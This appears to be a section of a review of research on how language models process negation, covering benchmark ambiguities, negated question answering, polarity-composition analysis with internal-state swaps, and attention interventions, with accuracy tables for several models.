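The floor is useful for exposing the weaknesses of small models like that one, but it probably underrates the strong models. For example, one premise is "Savir might be at the party", and the question is "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The benchmark counts "yes" as correct because the premise doesn't establish that Savir will probably come. But the premise doesn't rule that out either, so in NLI terms the pair is neutral, and neither "yes" nor "no" expresses that.

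This problem affects the invalid inferences in questions negated with "false", "incorrect" and "not probable", which make up about 13% of the prompts for each wording. Gemma 4 scored 85%, 87% and 88% on these three wordings, roughly what a model would score if it got only the doubtful items wrong. It scored 100% after rounding on "Is it valid to conclude that…?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that…?", where the expected answers are sound.

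The wording of the negation matters even more. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on questions that use "incorrect" or "invalid" and on the same questions with "not correct" or "not valid" instead.

| Model | "incorrect" or "invalid" | "not correct" or "not valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 91.5 | 37.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1 | 20.8 |
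| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2 | 29.8 |
| All 29 models | 52.3 | 33.6 |

A score of 17.5% on yes-or-no questions is too low to come from guessing, so Sonnet's answers must reflect a different interpretation of the question from the benchmark's. "Is it not correct that Savir might come?" is often a request for agreement in English, and a person who thinks he might come would say "yes", but the benchmark's correct answer is "no". Hasan and colleagues recognise this ambiguity and suggest that it confuses the models, but the scores fit just as well if the models consistently treat the question as a request for agreement. Testers can avoid the problem by putting the negation in the hypothesis and keeping the question affirmative.

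### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) reported a simpler failure in question answering. The researchers took questions from six existing datasets on facts, reasoning and images, and negated them with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", which gave 105,048 pairs of questions. They kept about half of the pairs for testing. If a model answers "Madrid" to "What is the capital of Spain?", it should name another city when asked what is not the capital.

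The researchers counted only cases where the model had answered the original question correctly, then checked whether it repeated that answer. The figures are percentages averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Original question right | Same answer after negation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 44.8 | 37.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 47.2 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 52.0 |
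| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 41.9 | 52.6 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 32.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 32.6 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 39.3 | 71.1 |

When a model did change its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as another city in place of a city. Models repeated the original answer more often when they were confident of it. They also tended to reuse certain replacements. If a model tends to answer "Paris" whenever a question asks for a city that is not something, it is more likely to fail on "What is not the capital of France?"

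People seldom ask negated questions like these, and a helpful assistant might take the "not" for a mistake. Three of the researchers reviewed 240 negated questions and unanimously judged almost all unambiguous, but a question with a clear literal meaning can still look like a mistake. Their test therefore shows how often models disregard a "not" but doesn't establish how often they misunderstand it.

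Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, obtained the opposite result for frontier models by telling them exactly what "not" means. Their prompts contain rules such as "proposition b is true if proposition c is not true", and the rules sometimes form a circle. Suppose *a* holds if *b* does, *b* holds if *c* doesn't, *c* holds if *d* doesn't, and *d* holds if *b* doesn't. No consistent assignment of true and false exists, so whether *a* holds depends on the kind of logic. One kind requires *a* to hold in at least one consistent assignment, so the answer is no. Another requires *a* to hold in every consistent assignment, so the answer is yes, because there are none. A third kind has a separate value for "undefined".

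Each prompt named the logic to use, and the researchers took the correct answers from programs that solve such rules. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got every item right on the main set of 120 rule systems. The three open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the logic, and gave different answers on more than half of the items when the researchers changed only the order of the rules.

Claude Sonnet 5 followed the specified logic perfectly on one test but repeated its original answer to 39.7% of the negated questions on the other. A general inability to process "not" can't explain both results. Such a model would probably handle "Katherine is not from India" correctly, but this is a guess until someone runs the templates.

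### Matching the event, then comparing the polarity

Doan and colleagues propose that models label sentences containing "not" in two steps, an idea they call the Polarity Composition Hypothesis. The model first checks whether the premise and hypothesis describe the same event. It compares their polarity only if they do. Polarity here means whether a sentence affirms or denies the event.

Let *p* be the polarity of the premise and *q* that of the hypothesis, with +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Let *m* be 1 if the events match and 0 if they don't. The answer depends on

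*r* = *m* × *p* × *q*

The hypothesis is true if *r* is +1, false if *r* is −1 and unknown if *r* is 0. For "John did not visit PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA", *r* is 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1, so the answer is "false". If the hypothesis is "John visited PlaceB", *m* is 0, so the answer is "unknown". With several premises, the model should add up their values of *r*, and only the matching premise contributes.

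This procedure is correct for these sentences because a premise and hypothesis about the same event entail each other when neither contains "not". It would give wrong labels for "dog" and "animal", where entailment holds in only one direction.

The researchers tested seven open models on pairs with matching events, on pairs that differed in the person, verb or place, and on prompts with three premises, only one of which was relevant. The table gives accuracy in percent.

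| Model | Events match | Events differ | Three premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7 | 94.8 | 98.1 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3 | 98.9 | 89.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1 | 57.4 | 91.6 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.9 | 51.7 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1 | 0.1 | 50.0 |

Only the first three models exceeded 85% on every test. The last two answered T almost every time, which is right for half the matching pairs and none of the others. OLMo and Granite compare polarities well but often give a definite answer about an event that the premise doesn't mention.

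Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini also distinguished the relevant premise from irrelevant ones. Adding or removing "not" in the relevant premise changed Qwen's preference between T and F 37 times as much as the same edit to an irrelevant premise, and Phi-4 Mini's 15 times as much.

### Swapping parts of the internal state

Correct answers don't show that a model uses these two steps, so Doan and colleagues intervened on the internal states of Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. Their method resembles the replacement of vectors in BERT by Geiger and colleagues, but it swaps only part of a vector. It uses two prompts, a base and a source. The researchers run both, take the vector at the same layer and position in each, and replace one component of the base vector with the source's:

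*h*′ = *h*<sub>base</sub> + *BB*<sup>T</sup>(*h*<sub>source</sub> − *h*<sub>base</sub>)

The matrix *B* holds 64 directions, and *BB*<sup>T</sup> keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them. Training adjusts *B* to find directions that carry the intended information, while the model stays fixed.

Suppose both sentences in the base prompt say that John visited PlaceA, so the answer is "true". In the source prompt, only the premise is negated, so the polarities disagree. If the 64 directions encode whether the polarities agree, then replacing their values with those from the source prompt should make the model answer "false" when it runs on the base prompt.

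A swap could also succeed by copying the source's answer, so the researchers added controls. To test for the hypothesis's polarity, for example, they used a source with "not" in both sentences. The source's answer is "true", but transferring only the hypothesis's polarity should change the base answer to "false". The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the predicted answer. Each figure is the lowest across the relevant controls, at the best layer.

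| Information swapped | Phi-4 Mini, end of hypothesis | Qwen3-8B, end of hypothesis | Phi-4 Mini, just before the answer | Qwen3-8B, just before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the premise | 68.3 | 70.2 | 41.7 | 15.3 |
| Polarity of the hypothesis | 77.0 | 88.1 | 52.4 | 13.3 |
| Whether the polarities agree | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Whether the events match | 88.4 | 90.7 | 68.9 | 62.9 |

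The two separate polarities are easiest to find just after the model reads the hypothesis. They fade by the time it answers, but whether they agree can still be found. This is what one would expect if the models combine the two polarities and then use only the result.

The directions that scored above 99% may simply hold the decision rather than the agreement, because "the polarities agree" and "the answer is true" are the same thing when the events match. Doan and colleagues acknowledge this. In another test, they copied the agreement component from a source whose events didn't match into a base whose events did. When the agreement was the same in both, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did in at most 13.5% of cases. The models may compute agreement differently, or not at all, when the events don't match.

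The best evidence for two interacting steps comes from swapping both components at once. The base prompt has mismatched events, so its answer is "unknown". The researchers inserted a match from one source and agreement information from another, whose own answer was also "unknown". The models then gave the predicted "true" or "false" in 62.8% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the model and the answer. Swapping only one component produced the predicted answer in at most 12.5% of cases.

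The directions came from sentences with "did not", but they also worked for "didn't", "never", "failed to" and "it is not the case that". The swap for agreement succeeded at least 98.3% of the time with these forms. "Failed to" contains no negation word, so the models represent something more general than the presence of "not".

### How far it transfers to MultiNLI

To test natural sentences, Doan and colleagues used sets of four MultiNLI pairs, made by negating neither sentence, only the first, only the second, or both. They found 155 sets, or 620 pairs, whose labels follow the pattern true, false, false, true. For comparison, they used another 101 sets in which every answer is "unknown". They reused the directions learned from the artificial sentences.

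Qwen3-8B labeled 80.2% of the 620 pairs correctly, and Phi-4 Mini 54.8%. Qwen got all four pairs right in 54.8% of the sets, and Phi-4 Mini in 18.1%. Swapping in the opposite agreement just before the answer produced the exact predicted label in 83.2% of cases for Qwen and 65.3% for Phi-4 Mini. The same swap at the end of the hypothesis produced it in only 25.9% of cases for Qwen and 36.9% for Phi-4 Mini.

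For event matching, swaps that should turn a definite answer into "unknown" worked 77.9% of the time in Qwen and 88.9% in Phi-4 Mini. Swaps in the other direction worked about 64% to 66% of the time. Doan and colleagues think that difficulty recognising matching events may be what limits the models on natural text. This is plausible, since two MultiNLI sentences rarely describe an event in identical words.

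The transfer is substantial but selective. The 155 sets are those where the sentences behave as if they entailed each other. The method does not account for the one-way entailments that make up much of ordinary NLI.

### When a model processes "not" and still answers wrongly

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., May 2026) tested six open models on 162 questions in four formats, with prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___", and compared the scores of two candidate words. The models scored the right word higher 92% to 97% of the time without the negation, but only 45% to 58% of the time with it. Some completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird".

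Adding the negation shifted the scores towards the right word in 95% to 98% of cases, but not far enough. The same distinction came up with "few squirrels gather".

Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention in the later layers, which favours words that commonly go with the topic. They blocked this attention by letting the last position attend only to itself and to the first position in the prompt. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose in all six models, to between 64% and 69%. These are the best results across all the layers where the block could start, so they are somewhat optimistic.

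They also examined how Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B build the meaning of a negated phrase. Early layers carry information about "not" to the word it modifies, and middle layers send the combined meaning to the end of the prompt. In more than 80% of examples, the output of these middle layers favoured words related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". In more than 30%, it also suppressed words related to the original concept. The models therefore mostly construct an alternative and, to a lesser extent, suppress the original concept.

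Zhou's and Doan's teams both found that models can process "not" internally and still give the wrong answer. On MultiNLI, Doan's swaps changed the direction of Phi-4 Mini's answers more reliably than the model labeled the pairs on its own. Both teams also found that information about negation starts near the relevant words, and that the middle layers convert it into a form the model can use at the end of the prompt.

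The studies differ on what goes wrong, probably because their sentences differ. A model has to overcome the strong association between "bird" and "fly", but there is no such association between John and PlaceA. Yoon and colleagues, who also used real facts, found that models still processed "not" when they failed, but more weakly. In one part of Gemma 3 12B that helps retrieve the original answer, attention to the relevant words fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated the original answer.

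Yoon and colleagues then trained Gemma to make a larger correction when it was more confident of the original answer. On the five datasets left out of training, the share of answers that changed rose from 46.9% to 85.0%, with little loss of general ability. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to a similar 86.5%, but the model kept giving the same few replacement answers. When its usual replacement was also the answer it had to avoid, it changed its answer only 18.8% of the time, compared with 34.2% before training.

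### Why "rarely" doesn't fit

The controlled sentences leave out "rarely" and other quantifiers. Zhou and colleagues also exclude "seldom", "nobody" and "unhappy". Given the premise "No one visited PlaceA" and the hypothesis "John visited PlaceA", the formula from Doan and colleagues returns "unknown" because the subjects differ, although the hypothesis is false.

"Rarely" causes a different problem because the formula treats every sentence as either affirming or denying an event. If "rarely" counts as a denial, "Ana rarely, if ever, cycles to work" contradicts "Ana sometimes cycles to work", though the pair should be neutral. If it counts as an affirmation, "Ana rarely cycles to work" entails that she cycles to work, which ignores "rarely". A researcher could run the swapping experiment with "rarely" in place of "did not" to see whether a model represents it like "never", like "sometimes"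 or differently from both.
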